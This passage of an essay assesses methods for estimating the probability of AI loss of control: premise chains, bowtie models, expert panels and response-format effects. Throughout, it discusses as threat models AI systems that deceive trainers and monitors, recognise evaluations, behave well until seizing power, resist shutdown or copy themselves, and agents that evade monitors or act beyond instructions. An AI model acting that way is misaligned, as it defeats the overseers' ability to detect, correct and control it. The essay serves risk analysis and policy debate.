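Users can also enter their own numbers, and one set of inputs shown in the article gives 0.37%, about a twenty-fifth of the reviewers' median. Any model's answer depends on its inputs, but these inputs can't be checked the way a pump's failure rate can be checked against maintenance records. The Analytica model also lets users include broader arguments, such as the one that a more capable species could displace humanity. If the premises imply 9%, and a user thinks the broader arguments alone imply 30% and gives the premises three times as much weight, the combined answer is about 14%. The 30% she entered is a direct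 estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The superforecasters' estimates for individual premises show where they disagreed with Carlsmith, which their overall estimate of 1% does not. They gave the first three premises a joint probability of 42%, twice his 21%, but gave the last three about 0.5%, against his 25%. They therefore expected power-seeking AI to be easier to build than he did, but were far more confident that people would cope with it.

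### Do long chains understate the risk?

Carlsmith considers the objection that multiplying the probabilities of many premises biases the result, a problem the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People may fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so assign the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain, in which case each added premise lowers the final probability. And the catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

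He replies that a short argument, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many separate things have to happen. A bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false. For example, somebody might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes of this type and would add a percentage point or two. He also worried that the estimate might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

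The superforecasters' answers give the objection a little support. Their six figures multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for all six together. In a separate question, they put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that such AI would then escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6%. These figures imply a 2.4% chance overall. But that question allowed more time and more ways for a catastrophe to happen, and a group's typical estimate of the total needn't equal the product of its typical estimates for the parts.

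Carlsmith's reply is a good defence of using a chain of premises, but it doesn't show that the product of their probabilities is accurate. A tendency to underestimate probabilities across the premises compounds with each one, and several of his probabilities are high enough for that to matter. Nobody can say how large the effect is, because there is no collection of similar chains whose outcomes are known.

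### A procedure for assessors

Barrett and Baum, and separately Carlsmith, each modeled one kind of disaster. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead offer a procedure for assessing any general-purpose AI system, with a workbook to record the results. They explain that they couldn't simply copy the nuclear method because no one can yet divide a modern AI system into working parts. An analyst can do this with a power grid, combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. An AI system may also fail in ways that no one has mapped. They compare the task to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

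The assessment follows a classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, and means of acting on the world, and of the areas of life it could harm. Assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They then trace a path from the system to the harm and place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The workbook combines the bands into a report card.

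The assessors supply the numbers, drawing on test results where there are any. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method is more complete than a single chain because it makes assessors consider possibilities they would otherwise have skipped, but it improves the probabilities less. An assessor who places a scenario between one in 1,000 and one in 100 is still directly estimating the probability of a fairly specific catastrophe, even if she has written out the steps first.

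### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint posted in June 2026 imitates a plant model most closely. It calculates a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. BlueDot's *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a similar but smaller course project, converts qualitative ratings of an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards into a range of likelihoods.

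The preprint's structure is a "bowtie", with a fault tree of causes on one side of the top event and an event tree of consequences on the other. There are six threats, such as deceptive AI and AI that resists shutdown. Each has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with a probability of failing. For deception, the central figures are a 20% threat and barriers that fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time:

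0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

The other five threats each contribute between 1.5% and 2.5%, and all six add up to 12.4%. The simulation gives a slightly higher total because some input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

The preprint takes its threats and barriers from writing on AI risk and infers its numbers from the same literature, though the sources often don't contain those numbers. It puts the failure rate of confining an AI to a sealed computer at 50% to 70%, based partly on accounts of a role-playing game in which one person, playing the AI, tries to talk another into letting it out. Its estimate for the threat of power-seeking draws on a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of human extinction. The preprint later reports that its result agrees with expert surveys, but this agreement provides very little support for the result because survey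 answers about the final catastrophe had already gone into the inputs.

The authors ran the simulation in a spreadsheet and confirmed the arithmetic with separate code, but they did not test any threat, barrier or link against observation.

The interval is so narrow because the simulation samples 23 inputs independently, so their errors mostly cancel. If a shared bias made all the inputs high or low together, the same ranges in the same diagram would give a 90% interval of about 6% to 24%, more than five times as wide. In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving only the six starting probabilities to the ends of their ranges changes the answer to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the published interval.

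Even the wider interval depends on the diagram being correct. The calculation treats barriers as failing independently, although an AI capable of deceiving its trainers might well deceive its monitors too. If the barriers within each path fail together as often as their individual rates allow, deception contributes 0.20 × 0.45 = 9% instead of 2.7%, and the total over all six paths is about 38%, with the central inputs unchanged. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't model such correlations, yet it describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness. That interval measures how far the result moves when the inputs vary separately within the paper's chosen ranges. It doesn't account for a missing threat, a wrong link or a badly chosen range.

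The half of the model that deals with consequences also contains a mistake. The paper reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 if control is lost, and infers that emergency measures would usually work. But under the paper's formula, that score already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the central inputs give about 14, which is above the scale's maximum because the formula adds up six overlapping consequences. The score is low mostly because the paper estimates that loss of control is unlikely.

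It is to the preprint's credit that a reader can find all this out, because the inputs and formulas are in the open.

### Are the premises parameters?

One step in the Analytica version of Carlsmith's chain is that developers will deploy misaligned systems, meaning ones that would seek power in ways people don't want. Is the probability of this step a parameter, like the frequency of a pipe break, or is it part of the final judgment relabeled as a parameter?

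It could reasonably be called a parameter. The question is much narrower than "Will AI cause a catastrophe?", and specific evidence bears on it, such as how companies test their products, what harms they are legally liable for, and whether they have released systems with known faults before. Somebody who studies corporate behaviour could answer it without an opinion on whether AI could overpower humanity. Nuclear parameters can't always be estimated by counting past events either. The experts who judged whether molten fuel could melt through a steel wall had few accidents to go on.

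One argument against asking experts for a model's parameters is that each expert has to imagine the conditions behind the question. To estimate the chance of deployment, she must assume that the earlier premises have come true and decide how capable the systems are, how well they hide their faults and how much warning people have had. Two experts who answer 20% and 70% may be picturing different worlds. The premises also depend on the same few beliefs. Carlsmith's reasons for his third and fourth premises both include how cautious developers are and whether people catch problems early, and early warnings also affect whether humanity can recover. A reader who thinks developers are more careful than Carlsmith does will therefore lower several numbers at once. By contrast, a metallurgist's opinion about cracks gives her almost no information about emergency pumps.

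The structure of Carlsmith's estimate also doesn't add knowledge that he lacked. He could multiply the six percentages himself, and adjust them if he disliked the result. The pipe-break panelists, by contrast, needed a plant model to turn their answers into a core-damage frequency.

The premises in Carlsmith's chain differ in how close they are to the final question. The first two are ordinary forecasts about technology and business that time will settle, and the chain shows how the final probability changes once they are settled. For example, treating the first premise as certain and changing nothing else raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 8%. The fifth premise, that a trillion-dollar disaster will grow into humanity's permanent loss of power, is nearly the same as the catastrophe itself, and the deployment premise falls between these extremes. An expert who reaches the fifth premise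 still has to judge the catastrophe directly, though under clearer conditions than if she had been asked only for the final probability. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about this part of the chain.

SaferAI's researchers seem to have reached a similar view. In their post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, they planned to extend the method behind their cyber models to loss of control. When the critic of those models called loss of control very different from the nuclear case, the researchers agreed, though they were less sure about cyberattacks. They said they were now pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature".

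Some approaches don't need a probability for every step. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on modeling loss of control, recommends the book of the same name by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. In her method, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and look for instructions that could be missing, late or wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adapts the method to AI, to help safety staff find routes to loss of control in the systems they manage. This kind of analysis could reveal that nobody has the authority to switch a system off, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether the risk is one in ten or one in 10,000.

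### The four tests of comparability

Loss of control does badly on all four tests of comparability with nuclear power, and worse than cyberattacks do.

The system has no defined boundary, and people disagree about what the top event is. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* notes that some researchers mean a sudden breakout by a powerful AI, others a slow loss of human influence as society grows dependent on AI, and others failures of systems already in use. The models reflect this disagreement. Barrett and Baum's tree requires an AI that improves itself, while Carlsmith's chain doesn't. The June 2026 preprint includes people's malicious use of an obedient AI, which many would not call loss of control, and this threat accounts for a fifth of its 12.4%.

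Modellers also lack physical knowledge of how the parts combine, which is why they use "AND/OR?" gates. Touzet and colleagues trace the problem to how developers make AI systems, by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, which leaves them without a blueprint for predicting the systems' behaviour. The links in these models are therefore opinions, and the experts who supply the probabilities usually have to accept or reject the links as well.

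Some of the model's parameters could be based on counted failures, as in nuclear risk models. The preprint assumes that monitoring fails to stop a deceptive AI 40% to 60% of the time. A developer could plant 100 attempts at sabotage in an AI system's work and count how many the monitors miss. If they missed five, the true miss rate for attempts of that kind would probably lie between 2% and 11%.

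However, the model requires the failure rate against an AI capable enough to threaten human control, and developers can only test the systems they have. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe also worried that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them. Carlsmith argues that, once deployed, a misaligned system with long-term goals might have reason to behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for a pump, which runs the same whether or not an inspector is present, and it is weakest for the AI systems most capable of threatening human control.

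### Incidents as precursors

The last test is whether people can count precursors against a known exposure. Fortune reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most of the cases were from May or June. Real incidents like these are the closest thing the field has to the NRC's event reports.

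We can't yet calculate a rate of misbehaviour from the 19 published cases, because we don't know how many tasks they came from or what share of misbehaviour OpenAI noticed and chose to disclose. Nineteen cases would be about two per million if they came from ten million tasks, but about two per billion if they came from ten billion. The cases are concentrated in May and June, which could mean that agents behaved worse in those months, that people used them more, or that staff were looking harder.

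The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of trouble, level 1 means signs seen only in research, level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, level 3 means consistent patterns across several uses, and level 4 means widespread incidents, evidence of strategic concealment or measurable harm. The scale is sensible as an alarm, since evidence that an AI was strategically hiding its actions would be alarming however rarely it happened. But the middle levels depend on how many incidents are discovered, so a tenfold increase in use could raise the level from 2 to 3 even if each system were as safe as before.

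A count of exposure would fix that problem, but not the harder one of judging how close an incident came to disaster. NRC analysts use a plant model to judge how close a precursor came to core damage, and no comparable model exists for OpenAI's 19 cases. An analyst also can't be sure whether an incident should raise or lower her estimate. Carlsmith expects visible failures to prompt recalls, new laws and better safety standards, so an incident could make his fourth premise more likely and his fifth less likely.

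AI incident records would still be worth keeping to the nuclear industry's standards, with compulsory reporting, agreed definitions and a count of the hours agents had worked. Analysts could then estimate how often agents evade their monitors or act beyond their instructions, and whether the rate was rising. This would give the early steps of a model parameters based on data, but the later steps, between an agent evading its monitors and people becoming unable to stop it, would still rest on judgment.

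## Asking experts directly for the probability of AI catastrophe

If the last steps of a model have to come from judgment, an analyst can save a lot of work by asking directly for the probability of the outcome. Several organisations have done this for AI. For outcomes this century, typical answers range across groups from one in 30 million to one in four, partly because people disagree and partly because the organisers asked in different ways.

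### Recent panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute project that surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month and compares their answers with the general public's. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of the period.

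The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. If progress is slow, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
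| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute calls the difference roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is about twelvefold, from a very low base. The written summary gives medians for these questions without the spread or the number of respondents, so a reader can't tell whether the experts clustered around 10% or split between 1% and 40%.

Respondents also estimated the chance of an equally deadly catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Some who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Such an expert may count a war in which AI played some part, while another counts only deaths that AI caused by itself.

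MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher figures for a much shorter period. The researchers used the Delphi method to question 272 experts from universities, AI safety institutes, governments and large companies about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of these, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming no new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, the mean stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

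MIT's threshold for catastrophe is far lower than LEAP's, which is about 800 million deaths. For MIT, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a less tangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy.

LEAP also asked about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. For the experts, that works out to a roughly 15% chance of one by 2031.

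MIT's results are hard to reconcile with this. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. It would be as low as 10% only if the catastrophes always occurred together. Perhaps MIT's experts were thinking mainly of intangible harms, which LEAP's question leaves out. MIT also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull far above the typical answer.

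### Experts against superforecasters

Superforecasters were a little more worried than experts about LEAP's smaller disaster, but experts were much more worried about human extinction in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants first made estimates privately, then debated online in teams, with cash prizes for those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute also asked 912 college graduates the same questions about extinction.

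| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | College graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |
| Death of at least 10% of people within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% | |

Months of debate barely changed the superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI, which went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The AI experts' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because the forecasters influenced one another, which makes the usual significance test unreliable, and the experts may have been reacting to the news.

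Some exchanges were unproductive. An expert would cite a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion. In other exchanges, one person pointed out a fact that the other had forgotten, and the other revised their forecast.

The institute then tried again with 22 people it had picked because they disagreed. Karger puts the concerned group's estimate at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thinks they understood each other's arguments well by the end. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other.

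The two groups agreed on some large questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. They were also close on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous. That may be so, but timing can't explain all of the sceptics' jump from 0.1% to 30%, because the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including large falls in population and very low well-being.

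### The wording of the question

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed many more people in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers in all. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 10% for a question about the same outcome happening because people couldn't control AI.

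The median probability was higher for extinction caused by losing control of AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different researchers answered each version of the question, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine, much as people give a higher probability that a car won't start when they see a list of possible causes.

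Many respondents were also unsure whether AI's effect would be good or bad, let alone how large. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones still gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

A question can also produce a figure that isn't a probability. In 2025 LEAP asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress up to that point. The institute's report presented the average answer as the probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, pointed out the mistake. A panelist who is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose "rapid" and the rest something slower would answer 23%, even though she is certain that most of them won't call progress rapid. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that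 the institute corrected the wording.

The correction matters for the catastrophe estimates in LEAP's ninth wave because each estimate assumes a particular speed of progress. To combine them into an overall probability, an analyst needs to know how likely each speed is, not what share of panelists will pick each label in 2030.

### One in 30 million

The response format has the largest known effect on the answers. After the college graduates had put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, the institute showed the same group ten examples of known probabilities. These included tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15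 million.

The first of those answers is 600,000 times smaller than the original, while the concerned group and the sceptics differ by a factor of about 250.

The institute had changed both the format and the examples, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Karger's team later removed the least likely examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger suggests that they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to convey that the risk was very small. Someone who wanted to convey that might write 1% or 2% on a percentage scale, where the smallest whole number above zero is 1.

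Neither format is known to give the better answer. The first encourages respondents to stay between 1 and 99, and the second gives them tiny numbers to copy. As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute hadn't tried the comparison on experts or superforecasters. They would probably be harder to sway, since most had thought about the risk before or were used to working with probabilities. But even a shift a few thousand times smaller than the public's would matter. If the format changed answers by only a factor of 100, the experts' 3% would become 0.03%.

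Errors like these do the most damage when the true probability is very low. An expert who says 2% when the true probability is one in 30 million overstates it by a factor of 600,000, but she is off by only about two percentage points, so the error feels small. To overstate the probability by the same factor with an answer of 60%, she would have to call a one-in-a-million event more likely than not, and few people would make that mistake about an event they understood.

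The difference between a 2% chance of extinction and a one in 30 million chance is large in a cost-benefit calculation. With eight billion people alive, the first means 160 million expected deaths and the second about 270. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth would cost about $60 per life saved at the first probability, making it one of the best bargains in public policy. At the second, it would cost about $37 million per life saved, more than regulators usually accept.

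As a remedy, Karger proposes testing response formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, bee stings or falling fridges. A project led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov found early signs that some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though from only a few hundred people. Such tests can show how to help people express small probabilities, which AI experts also struggle to do, but they can't give experts the knowledge of AI they would need to arrive at a small probability.

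### What the record of AI forecasts can tell us

The natural way to choose between a panel that answers 3% and one that answers 0.38% would be to test both on seed questions, meaning questions with known answers, about the same kind of quantity. No such questions exist for extinction, so researchers have looked at nearer-term questions about AI instead.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts gave it 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

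The experts did better on those four questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38. Both were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. On average, individual forecasters in either group did no better than simply assuming nothing would change or extending the current trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy considerably.

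*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found the same pattern over a later 18-month period. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent didn't expect AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had been more optimistic than most, but had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

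Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with year-end results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that SaferAI used, the median was 20 points too low. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

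Superforecasters who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction too. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was five times higher with rapid progress than with slow. If the tournament's superforecasters had assumed slow progress and should have assumed rapid, a crude correction would raise their 0.38% to 1.9%, which is still below the experts' 3%. The sceptics in the later study had also expected AI to outperform people at nearly everything by 2100, and still put the risk at 0.1%. They differ from the concerned group mostly about what such AI would do and how people would respond, and benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

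The tournament's data support this. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Karger adds that people who disagreed about extinction had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. Someone who expects a flat line and someone who expects an exponential curve may predict nearly the same thing for the first few years.

Some more useful questions will be answered in 2030, including several on AI's effects on the wider economy. But *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 paper by Karger, Atanasov and Philip Tetlock, describes a built-in limitation of tournaments. Although existing tournaments are good at tracking short-term events that might be precursors of a disaster, someone still has to judge how much those events raise the probability of the disaster itself.

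### What would change an expert's mind?

One way to elicit an expert's judgment is to ask how likely they would consider a catastrophe if a particular event had happened by a certain date, and how likely if it had not. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, treats these conditional questions as a way of drawing out the model in an expert's head. The expert estimates the probability of an earlier event C, and the probability of a catastrophe U with and without C. The analyst then combines these three numbers in the kind of weighted average that Ravinder and colleagues studied.

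In Molly's example, an expert who first said 10% arrives at 13% by this method. The expert might give C a 20% chance, with a 45% chance of catastrophe if C happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so the total is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.13. The expert can then decide whether to believe the 10% or the 13%.

This is parameter elicitation on a small scale, except that the expert can choose the events. The analyst can repeat it for other events and build a tree, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in experiments on AI between 2022 and 2023. Two experts can then fill in each other's trees, which shows whether they disagree about how likely an event is, what it would mean, or whether it belongs in the tree. Molly warns that people divide the world up differently, so two questions that look separate to one expert may be almost the same to another, who thinks both depend on whether institutions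 are competent.

In the institute's study of the 22 people, one of the most informative possible events was a finding by an independent AI evaluator such as METR that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030. If it did happen, they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

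These three numbers imply a fourth. By Bayes' rule, the chance of such a finding by 2030, given that AI does eventually cause a catastrophe, is

P(C|U) = P(U|C)P(C)/P(U) = 0.01 × 0.01/0.001 = 10%.

The sceptics therefore think that if AI is going to cause a catastrophe this century, there is a 90% chance that this warning won't come by 2030. If it doesn't, their estimate should fall only from 0.1% to about 0.09%. Molly measures a question's usefulness by its mutual information, which is how much learning whether C happened would reduce uncertainty about U on average. On the sceptics' numbers, learning the answer to the METR question would remove about 2% of their uncertainty.

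For the study as a whole, the institute expected one of its best near-term questions to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by about one. People who weigh evidence perfectly could end up in the same position, so this isn't necessarily a sign of stubbornness. Suppose both groups agreed that some event was ten times as likely if AI was heading for catastrophe than if it wasn't, and the event then happened. Each group would multiply its odds by ten. The sceptics would go from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group from 25% to 77%. The gap between them would grow from about 25 percentage points to about 76, even though they had read the evidence identically.

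Conditional questions are still a partial test of a direct estimate. They expose inconsistent answers, and they commit an expert in advance to how they would update. A sceptic who said METR's finding would raise their estimate, but stays at 0.1% after seeing it, will have to explain why. However, these questions only test how an expert updates, not the estimate the expert started from.

### Should policymakers use the numbers?

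The main argument for asking directly is that an expert can use everything she knows. She can consider politics, corporate habits, the history of other technologies and routes to disaster that no model includes, and she doesn't have to accept premises she thinks are badly worded. This is a real advantage when the subject is AI, because a modeler who picks one causal structure has already sided with some experts over others. Molly ranks new technologies as the least predictable because experts disagree about the causes as well as the probabilities.

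Karger makes a more modest case for publishing estimates. People who debate AI policy already assume, usually without saying so, that the risk is or isn't large enough to matter. Published estimates give them specific numbers to argue about, even if both experts and superforecasters turn out to be wrong. He compares this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is limited, because economists can check their forecasts against monthly inflation figures.

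Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can be trusted if it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory, but extinction by AI has neither. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, and nobody can measure how accurate that judgment is for events this rare.

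Percentages also gain authority as they circulate. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on social media that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) objected that the figure sounds scientific, as if he knew something that others don't. But the article misstates the deadline as 2030, which would more than double the risk per year.

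MIT's study argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. But engineers usually apply such limits to a calculated or counted frequency of a defined harm, while MIT's 10% is an average of opinions about harms that include the loss of privacy. The study's recommendation for stronger safeguards may well be right, but the survey supports it less strongly than the comparison with a safety limit suggests.

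One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a government that refuses to use a number still makes a judgment about the risk. If it does nothing, it has in effect decided that the risk is too small to act on. They would answer that it should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Karger has a similar hope. He suspects that two people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might both support making AI companies legally liable for harm, in which case researchers could ask about the policy directly. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey that asked about policy directly, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

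Inexpensive measures such as incident reporting, outside testing and better security are probably worth having whether the risk is 3% or 0.03%. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and whether it was worthwhile could depend on where the risk falls within the range in which the response format changes people's answers most. Policymakers considering a halt therefore need an estimate of the probability, but they have no good way to check the one they are given.

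AI developers have sometimes described the risk in words instead. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk rated the danger from its own model as very low but not negligible and gave no percentage. A verbal rating avoids false precision, but readers have to guess what it means. Karger recalls that on a *New York Times* podcast Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about whether AI would cause human extinction, but put the chance at maybe 15% when the host asked whether she thought it was zero.
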